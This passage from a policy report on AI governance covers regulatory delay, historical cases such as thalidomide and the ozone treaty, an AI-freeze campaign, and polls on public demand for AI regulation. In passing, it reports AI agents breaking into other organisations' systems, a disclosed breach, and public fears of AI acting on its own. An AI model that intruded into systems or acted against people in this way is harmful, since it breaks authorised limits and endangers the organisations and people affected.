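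*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher outcome of the economic side of this process, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic needs. Because no single system or event causes the loss of control, much of prevention would, according to the paper, consist of managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Generous benefits would prevent poverty but not necessarily the loss of political power, since a government that pays benefits can also cut them.

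If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a given amount of public pressure should achieve less as human labour becomes less important. Pensioners are a possible counterexample, because they do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them for their votes. Norway is another, because it earns a large part of its income from oil and gas and has remained democratic. One possible reply is that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, police and army. Election results take effect partly because officials and soldiers obey the winner, so if machines did those jobs, whoever controlled the machines would matter more.

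*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is far from certain, because millions of newly unemployed people could strike, riot or elect a government that taxes automation heavily while they still have much of their leverage. The outcome depends on whether the losses come fast enough to provoke resistance or slowly enough for people to adapt to each one.

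The theory explains little of the delay up to 2026, because governments and companies still depended on human workers. Even at OpenAI, agents completed only 25% of assignments to write code for running models, according to Infobae. The theory is more useful as a reason to act soon, since the same law may be harder to pass in ten years than now.

### Why delay can be prudent

A government may have good reasons to wait, although all these theories make delay look like a failure. The American Academy of Actuaries describes an "information problem": a new innovation may disappear soon after officials write rules for it, and rules written too early may regulate too much or too little. For AI, the obvious risk is a definition that covers harmless software and misses dangerous software.

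Whether officials should wait to regulate AI depends on what they would learn and what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a rule written today has a 40% chance of being badly designed, which would cost $5 billion, and a rule written in a year has a 10% chance. Waiting then saves an average of 0.3 × $5 billion, or $1.5 billion. Waiting is the better choice if a year without the rule adds a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, for an average cost of $1 billion, but not if it adds a 2% chance, for an average cost of $2 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so reasonable officials can disagree about waiting even if they agree about everything else.

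Early rules can also protect the companies that already dominate a market. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year takes 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, but 50% of the revenue of one earning $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold does, but then a small company with a dangerous model escapes the rule. Bad rules also become entrenched, because some companies will defend them after hiring staff and buying software to comply. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to laws as much as to the technologies they regulate.

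The forecasts behind calls for urgency may be wrong. In the AI Futures Project's prominent model of AI timelines, changing one assumption moves the arrival of the first AI that fully automates coding between 2028 and 2050, according to METR's January note on limitations. Naam calculates that the project's original scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could handle by a factor of more than 100. A strict law written for 2028 could deprive a country of useful products for two decades if the danger came in 2050. But the danger could also come earlier than forecast, so uncertainty about the date doesn't justify assuming it is late.

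Some people who think law is too slow prefer soft law: standards, guidelines and codes that have no legal force. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, concedes that it "may be the worst form of governance, except for all the others". An industry body can revise a code in weeks. A shared code may be all that developers need in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if the others do. It would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever the others do, because it carries no penalty for racing.

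The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical requirements, which depend on knowledge that officials do not yet have. It is much weaker for incident reporting, which supplies that knowledge. An emergency power to stop a model also needs little foresight, since officials use it only once they have evidence of danger, though they could still abuse it.

A prudent delay in regulation can look the same from outside as one caused by regulatory capture. The European Union's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems could be either, since companies that dislike a rule and officials who doubt it both ask for more time. Officials' actions during the delay are better evidence than the reasons they give. A government that collects incident reports while a rule is postponed will be able to write a better rule. If it postpones the reports too, it will know little more when the delay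 ends, and more hospitals and businesses will depend on the systems it has yet to regulate.

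## How earlier technologies came under public control

In earlier disputes over technology, historians can date the warning, the public alarm and the law, which nobody can yet do for AI. Four of these disputes had very different outcomes. The United States tightened its drug law within a year of the warning about thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, but governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze drew about a million people to one march but never secured the treaty it wanted. European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops for more than five years, although nobody had shown that eating them harmed anyone.

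| Case | First credible warning | What drew attention | Public pressure | Industry's position | First binding rule | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | November 1961 | Newspaper story, July 1962 | National alarm | Opposed the bill, then bargained over it | US Drug Amendments, October 1962 | Under 1 |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | June 1974 | Aerosol debate, 1974–75; Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Shoppers gave up aerosol sprays | Largest producer opposed limits until 1986 | US aerosol ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 4; 13 |
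| Nuclear freeze | April 1980 (the freeze proposal) | Reagan's arms build-up; a 1983 television film | Marches, ballot questions | The government, as the only buyer, opposed it | No freeze; US–Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | Over 7 |
| GM crops in Europe | July 1974 | Mad cow disease and the first GM soybean shipments, 1996 | Protests, pressure on supermarkets | Seed companies opposed limits; supermarkets gave way | European directive, 1990 | Nearly 16 |

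The start dates are partly a matter of choice. Physicists warned of a nuclear arms race in 1945, 35 years before the freeze proposal, and the 1974 warning about genetic engineering concerned laboratory experiments, not crops.

### Thalidomide and the stalled drug bill

Doctors in dozens of countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness. On 15 November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told its manufacturer that he suspected the drug of causing severe malformations in newborns, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with such defects, many with shortened or missing limbs.

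Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States at the time. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept sending the application back for better evidence. The company complained to her superior, who supported her. But the law barely controlled trials, and the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian John Swann, attributes about ten American cases of birth defects to this supposed trial and about seven to tablets that parents had brought from abroad.

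A drug bill was already before Congress, but its main purpose was to lower prices. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the industry in 1959 and introduced the bill in April 1961. It would have weakened drug patents and given the FDA more control over testing. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it.

Wilbur Cohen, who managed health legislation for President John F. Kennedy, described the deadlock in an oral history, *Wilbur J. Cohen* (National Library of Medicine, 1974). When Kennedy suggested that he work out a compromise with Kefauver on patents, Cohen said he would do so only under orders, because a deal with Kefauver would not win over another senator. By April 1962, a subcommittee had set aside the plan to make companies license their patents to rivals. In *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*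 (1962), Kennedy asked the committee's chairman to pass the rest of the bill and to let the government withdraw drugs of doubtful safety or effectiveness. Cohen then negotiated with the committee's Republican counsel and the drug industry's lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, without Kefauver's staff. He preferred to have Cutler in the room because the senators would have consulted Cutler anyway.

News of the birth defects alone did not break this deadlock. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen the affected children in Europe, told Congress about them that spring, and the few press reports that followed had little effect. Kefauver and his staff then gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, which ran it on the front page on 15 July. Nineteen days later, Kennedy's *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962) proposed amendments to strengthen the bill. Kennedy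 signed the bill into law on 10 October.

Time's *New Drug Law* attributed the law to the national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The shock explains why the law passed when it did, but the investigation had given Congress a bill to pass. Eighty-seven days would have been very little time to draft such a law from scratch and agree on it.

The public alarm saved only part of Kefauver's bill. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and patients in trials had to give informed consent. But Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts. The law therefore did little about drug prices, Kefauver's original complaint. A sponsor who waits for a disaster may win only the parts of a bill that seem relevant to that disaster.

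Critics doubt that the law would have prevented the harm that led to it. The Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the news broke and might well have approved it, and quotes two drug researchers who believed the drug would have passed even under the 1962 rules. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* says that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, and calls the law a product of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". The objection is fair about approval but not about trials, because companies now had to give the FDA their trial plans in advance and keep records of who received the drug. These requirements would have made it much harder to hand out 2.5 million tablets unnoticed.

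The law also had a drawback. By Tantibanchachai's figures, the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs presumably did not work, and the law was supposed to stop those, but others might have helped patients.

A disaster had revived a stalled drug bill once before. In 1937, a company dissolved a useful medicine in a chemical relative of antifreeze and tested the mixture for taste but not for safety, which was legal. After patients died, Congress took up bills it had neglected and passed the 1938 law that later allowed Kelsey to refuse thalidomide. Newspapers reported her refusal in 1962, so the earlier reform helped bring about the later one.

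### A treaty before the proof was complete

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were too stable to break down near the ground. They would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would release their chlorine, and each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the radiation that causes skin cancer would reach the ground.

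Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The ban was fairly easy because manufacturers could use another gas or a pump. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning, and DuPont, the largest producer, resisted further limits until 1986. It then supported an international limit and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

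Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 but had not settled its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments acted under uncertainty. They managed this partly by agreeing at first to cut CFC use by only about half over more than a decade, and to review the cut as the science improved. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

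### Mass support without a freeze

In 1980, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried, and 59% of voters approved it. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an advocate's account that draws on Henry Maar's history *Freeze!*, says that later ballot questions reached about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. An estimated one million people marched to Central Park in June 1982. Polls found that at least 70% of respondents supported the proposal.

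In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. In a Gallup poll soon afterwards, 24% of respondents named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July. The House of Representatives had passed a symbolic resolution for a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149. Every major Democratic candidate for president then endorsed the freeze, and the nominee, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states to Reagan, who had rejected the freeze. Randy Kehler, who had organized the first ballot questions on the freeze, later regretted the alliance with politicians who used it mainly to express dissatisfaction with Reagan.

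Whether the campaign failed depends on how much credit it deserves for what followed. Reagan became more interested in arms control, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Both countries eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%, far more than a freeze would have done. Maar gives public pressure much of the credit. Many conservatives instead credit the new American missiles in Europe, which a freeze would have blocked, for giving the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, which the American campaign did not cause, also mattered. The campaign probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but it is impossible to measure how much it contributed to the result.

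The gains were also less permanent than a law. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired on 5 February 2026 (Common Dreams, *Eliminating Nuclear Weapons*).

### GM crops and the supermarkets

European law on GM organisms came before most public concern about them. A 1990 directive required approval for each release of a GM organism, years before anyone tried to sell such crops in Europe on a large scale. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. American GM soybeans arrived that autumn, when many Europeans had little reason to trust officials who called a food safe.

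Activists put pressure on supermarkets as well as governments. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain that a few large chains dominated European food retailing and competed on their reputations. Once one chain had removed GM ingredients from its own products, its rivals had a strong reason to do the same. European approvals of new GM crops stopped in late 1998 and resumed in 2004, after stricter rules on labelling and tracing were introduced. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. European control over GM crops was strong, but it is a poor example of control in proportion to the danger.

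### Why the outcomes differed

Visible victims help to explain why the drug law passed so quickly. The other campaigns relied on forecasts or suspicion, and the freeze campaign got its most vivid images from a film. But countries agreed to the ozone treaty even though no one could trace any patient's cancer to a spray can.

Control was easier where people had cheap substitutes. A shopper could buy a pump spray or conventional soybeans, and a doctor could prescribe another sedative, but neither superpower had a substitute for nuclear weapons that it trusted. Control was also easier where a few companies made the product and inspectors could check a limit. Governments could count tonnes of CFCs and test a shipment for modified DNA. They could also count missile silos by satellite, but critics of the nuclear freeze doubted that anyone could verify a halt to warhead production.

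An existing draft or legal framework gave policymakers a way to act on public concern. American senators had Kefauver's bill, European governments had their directive, and the ozone negotiators had a framework convention from 1985. The freeze campaign had only a four-page proposal and no agreed treaty text.

Four cases with at least five differences cannot establish which difference decided the outcome. The freeze campaign lacked a substitute, a treaty text and the president's support, and any of these could explain its failure. The cases also cannot show how often control succeeds. If 100 technologies caused alarm and governments controlled ten, someone who chose four cases from those ten would conclude that governments usually succeed. Historians of regulation often begin with a law that passed, so they easily miss technologies that never got one. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the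 1920s, but the United States did not start removing the lead until the 1970s, so a historian writing in 1965 would have had no such law to study.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

The clearest difference between AI and earlier technologies is how easily AI can be copied. A factory has to make every kilogram of CFCs, but anyone with a model's published weights can copy them for almost nothing. GM seeds are more like AI in this respect, because farmers can grow more of them. Europe could still limit them because supermarkets refused GM crops and laboratories could detect them. Buyers have no equally reliable way to tell which AI model a supplier has used.

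AI can be regulated without a separate rule for each of its many uses. CFCs also had many uses, from insulating foam to cleaning circuit boards, and the Montreal Protocol limited their total amount instead of regulating each use, weighting each chemical by its power to destroy ozone. Computing thresholds in AI laws work similarly, but chemists could estimate the ozone loss from a kilogram of CFCs much more accurately than anyone can judge a model's danger from the computing power used to train it.

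The slow cases are discouraging because AI is progressing quickly, whereas CFCs were the same chemicals in 1987 as in 1974. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, a law passed as quickly as the 1962 drug amendments would arrive after about three doublings, and a treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would arrive after about 40, though nobody should expect the trend to last that long.

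The small number of suppliers is the best reason for optimism about controlling advanced AI. A handful of companies train frontier models, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips they use. Inspectors could watch those chips more easily than they could watch every user of AI. But when governments restricted CFCs, DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes, and an AI developer that stopped training new models would have no comparable substitute to sell. It could keep selling its current models, but its investors have put in money expecting much better ones.

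American officials also lack the power Kelsey had. She could prevent harm by withholding permission, but an AI company does not need permission to release a model.

### Irreplaceable and the new freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze has nevertheless become a model for some opponents of AI. The advocacy group Irreplaceable, which says it wants everyday Americans to have "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", began a seven-figure campaign in the week of 30 November 2026 to halt all frontier AI development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. The Nation, which urged activists in September to copy the freeze, praises its original demand as simple enough to understand without a technical degree, but concedes that the danger of nuclear weapons was more obvious than that of AI.

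The group dates from 28 August, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Partners in its student-focused walkout of 20 October included National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. The Protos article, which is openly hostile, reports that the group paid organizers $2,000 a week, did not disclose its donors and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. It also quotes a sceptic who called the effort astroturfing, a paid campaign that pretends to be a popular one. Most large movements employ staff, and paying organizers doesn't make their supporters fake. The undisclosed donors are a better reason for caution, because the public cannot check whose interests the campaign serves.

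Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, rejects the movement as a model and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Maar believes the freeze campaign influenced a president, and a campaign can do that even if its policy is poor. Because Krauthammer was judging the policy, Rothman's criticism is more about whether an AI freeze would be wise than whether the tactics could work.

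The campaign's timetable raises a more practical problem. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to build a coalition in 2027, seek every politician's endorsement in 2028 and have binding federal rules in place by 1 January 2030. That is 37 months after the freeze campaign began, or about nine doublings at four months each. The 2028 step could also make the freeze one party's cause, to be lost with its candidate, which is the risk Kehler came to regret. The plan also has no step for reaching an agreement with China, which leaves it open to objections from opponents who fear losing a race to China. Forsberg designed her proposal to answer that kind of objection by asking both superpowers to stop together.

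## What polls and survey experiments show about public demand

In polls from autumn 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and wanted the government to keep it under human control. Very few wanted development to stop, so the freeze that Irreplaceable is campaigning for goes further than most Americans want.

The Associated Press-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September surveyed 2,140 adults, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and weighting the answers to match the population usually increases it slightly. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say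 too fast. About 81% thought human control was highly important, while 45% said the same of competing with China.

Neither party had gained much from public concern about AI. On this issue, 39% of respondents trusted neither party, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Voters who want slower development therefore have no obvious party to vote for, which makes it harder for public opinion to become political will.

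CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States could slow development and stay ahead if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to give some of it up. Otherwise politicians would have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead, and they can't tell from these answers which the public would prefer.

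People also want human control over particular decisions. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make final decisions on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. An employer could meet this demand by having someone sign off on the AI's choices, but the experiments on supervisors suggest this person would often miss the AI's mistakes.

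The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, taken after a summer of news about agents breaking into other organizations' systems. In the poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Overall, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The critics felt more strongly, with 17% of respondents calling it extremely bad and 2% calling it extremely good.

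### How opinion has changed

Worry about AI has grown since 2023. A December 2025 Fox News survey found 63% of registered voters extremely or very worried, up 7 points overall in two years and 13 points among those under 30. Over much of the same period, the share of adults in the Rutgers data who had tried at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes use rising while opinions got worse, so wider use has not made the public as a whole less worried.

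Heavy users of AI are more positive about it than non-users, but most still want more regulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, compared with 9% of non-users. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 71% of non-users. People who like AI probably use it more, so these figures do not show that using it changes anyone's mind.

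Annenberg's survey is especially useful for measuring change because mostly the same people answered the same questions twice in 2026, in February–March and June–July. The second round had 1,320 respondents and a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
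| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only opposition to data centres clearly changed. The intervals for changes on the other questions include zero, so opinion on them may not have moved. A data centre gives people something definite to oppose, because it is a large building that may go up nearby and use local power and water. By contrast, someone who wants more regulation has to follow a bill through Congress.

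Many respondents also changed their answers between the two rounds. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.55 on data centres and 0.64 on AI's effect on the country, where 1 means that everyone kept the same relative position. Some had presumably learned something new, and others may never have had a firm opinion.

Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Other polls show no clear surge in concern after the disclosure. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast, compared with 64% in an Associated Press-NORC poll in September. The pollsters and the wording differed, so the lower figure may not mean that concern fell. But if the breaches had shocked the whole country, the September figure should have been higher.

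### Opinion in other countries

Americans were less likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly than people in any other country in a 30-country survey by the polling company Ipsos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the survey, which covered 23,216 adults in March and April 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to do this, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. In Great Britain, where the government had still not introduced a bill on frontier AI by autumn 2026, 39% did.

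This kind of distrust can weaken demand for a law even among people who fear the technology, because they may not expect the law to work. It could also lead them to prefer rules made elsewhere. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Many people are both hopeful and nervous about AI. In the Ipsos survey, 59% said products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year. The survey predates most of the events that made human control a political issue, so it is a better guide to differences between countries than to opinion at the end of 2026.

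A German survey from June 2023 suggests why people who fear AI may still disagree about a law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses the survey's telephone interviews with 1,506 people. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the EU's proposed rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Awareness of the rules depended mostly on whether people had looked for information about AI. A government that wants public support for a particular law may therefore have to persuade people that the law is well designed, since warning them about AI might only raise support for rules in general.

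### Support and salience

Support is the share of people who favour a measure, and salience is how much the issue affects their vote. A measure can have high support but very low salience.

Suppose 800 of a district's 1,000 voters support a strict AI safety law, and 3% of those supporters would change their vote because of it. A candidate who backs the law gains 24 votes from them. But if 20% of the 200 opponents would also change their vote, perhaps because many of them have jobs that depend on a data centre, she loses 40 votes and is 16 worse off for taking the popular position. If 6% of the supporters cared enough to switch, she would gain 48 votes and come out 8 ahead.

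A poll that asks only about AI cannot show how voters rank it against other issues. In May 2026, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Someone can give either answer and still vote entirely on prices or health care. A better test is to ask people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, because they then have to think of the issue themselves and put it ahead of everything else. When Gallup did this after *The Day After* was broadcast, 24% named nuclear war.

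Fewer people feel personally at risk from AI than expect it to do harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. In the spring, only 29% worried about losing their own job or hours to it, but another 30% were not working, so the worried made up about two in five of those who were. Personal experience can make an issue salient, so if these people start to lose work, AI could become a voting issue for them even if overall support for regulation stays the same.

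People can also want AI development to slow down while expecting less progress than experts do. Stanford HAI reports that expert and public forecasts of AI capabilities agreed in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast but does not expect it to become very powerful has less reason to make it their main concern than an expert who also thinks it is moving too fast.

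### How wording changes answers

Politicians who argue against regulation often say that it would let China win. In two Fox News surveys, mentioning this argument in the question made almost no difference to support for caution.

| Survey | First option | Second option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
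| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting public interests | Promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Ipsos and Google, published 2026, in Stanford HAI | Protecting industries through regulation | Advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI | 41% to 58% |

Each Fox survey interviewed about 1,000 registered voters and had a margin of error of 3 points. The overall results were nearly the same, but the results by age group differed. When the question named China, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour speed. When the question didn't name China, 88% of the older group put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of the younger group. Mentioning China may have made some older voters less cautious, and something else in the wording may have made younger voters more cautious. However, the age groups are small, and the questions differ in other ways and were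 asked five months apart. Isolating the effect would take an experiment that randomly assigned people one of two questions, identical except for the mention of China.

The Ipsos and Google question shows a much larger difference. It described the gains from AI as advances in medicine and science, and regulation as protection for industries. Majorities in most of the countries surveyed preferred innovation; exceptions included India, South Africa and Ireland. Many people who want protection from dangerous AI would not mind if AI put an inefficient company out of business. The survey covered several countries and Fox polled only Americans, so wording doesn't explain the whole difference, but the result is a reason not to treat all questions about innovation and regulation as equivalent.

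Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a "not sure" option. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little on AI and only 1% were unsure. A 2025 survey across the 50 states, which Stanford HAI also reports, asked whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough, and let people answer "not sure". About a third chose that answer, while 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far. Americans in both surveys leaned towards more regulation, but about a third of the country may have no settled view on it.

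The answer options affect results even more clearly when polls ask who should regulate, so supporters and opponents of preemption can both cite real figures. In Annenberg's spring survey, people could choose between the federal government (52%) and the states (15%), and a third were unsure. Fox's December survey offered the states, Congress, the president, the industry and no regulation, and 26% chose the states. Fox's May survey let people give a great deal of responsibility to more than one body, and 39% gave it to the states, 51% to the federal government and 54% to the technology industry.

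Answers about trust in regulators are just as sensitive to wording. In 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while Pew, polling at almost the same time, found that 44% trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. The polls used different methods, but they also asked different questions. Some people may trust their country without trusting the current administration, and others may expect regulation that is effective but not responsible.

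Campaign groups also commission polls and choose the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow and heavily regulated development. The institute's campaigning is a reason to read the wording closely, but Fox News, which does not campaign on the issue, found at least as much support for caution.

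### A choice experiment in seven countries

Ordinary poll questions cover one thing at a time, but a real law combines several features, some of which a voter may dislike. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features that vary at random. This randomization lets the researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

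They surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, about 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing or in warfare, and then compared pairs of proposed regulations. Each person did this three times for each of the three uses, which made nine pairs. The proposals varied in three ways:

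- Objective: strengthen people's safety against harm from AI, or strengthen innovation in AI.
- Who develops the rules: government authorities or technology firms.
- Level: national or international.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point gap. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

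The 12-point gap looks small beside the 61 points in Fox's May survey, partly because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same objective. Nobody could choose by objective in those pairs, about 43% of the total, so they pull both figures towards 50%. In the remaining pairs, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time, which is a clear preference but still much weaker than the one Fox found. People in the experiment also had to weigh the other two features, so some may have chosen an innovation proposal because they preferred who would write the rules or the level at which the rules would apply.

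About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to ignore the apparent question and tick two particular answers. Excluding them left the results much the same, if anything slightly stronger. Respondents also chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time. This does not bias the estimates, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many choices were close to a guess.

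The preference for government over firms is less robust than the preference for safety, because it varied with the order in which people saw the topics. Compared with the first topic, it was about 4 points stronger on the second and about 3 points stronger on the third. Since the average preference was only about 3 points, people must have had little or no preference for government on their first topic. The preference for safety did not depend reliably on the order.

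#### Differences between countries

Respondents agreed more about safety than about who should provide it.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
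| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

China's result on safety was in the same direction as the other countries' but was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.072). It was significant without the survey weights, so it does not show that Chinese respondents are indifferent to safety. They were also the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation. The two findings are compatible because a person can want the state to regulate AI in order to develop it faster.

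The lack of support for international rules in China and the United States especially matters for human control because a global slowdown would need both countries' agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's views often follow their country's competitive position. Fox's May survey fits the American result. Voters split 51% to 49% over whether to coordinate with other countries, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans preferring to act alone. An average that shows no preference can therefore hide two large groups that disagree. Support for international rules was stronger for proposals about warfare, so military AI may be an easier place to start, though even there Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules.

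Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that the least popular of the eight possible regulatory packages combines innovation, rules made by firms and national authority, which they consider close to current American policy. The most popular combines safety, government and international cooperation, and they place the EU's AI Act near it. They argue that policies so far from public preferences risk losing trust and increasing resistance. That is plausible, but the experiment measured preferences at one moment and did not track whether people acted on them. Each choice task also offered two kinds of regulation, without the option of having none.

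#### The gap between elite and other respondents

Lawmakers tend to be better educated and better paid than their voters. To see whether such people have different preferences, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of the three. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker in the elite group, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

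If legislators resemble the elite respondents, they may underestimate how strongly their voters want safety put first. But elite respondents were also keener than other respondents to have government write the rules, so such legislators would not necessarily favour the industry.

Some of the gap between elites and non-elites may come from the mix of countries. High-income respondents made up 35% of the sample in China and 48% in India, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India also had the weakest preferences for safety, and China had the strongest preference for government. An elite group with many Chinese and Indian members would therefore show the same pattern even if elites and non-elites agreed within every country. The researchers call the comparison exploratory because they did not plan it before collecting the data.

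### Messages and political cues

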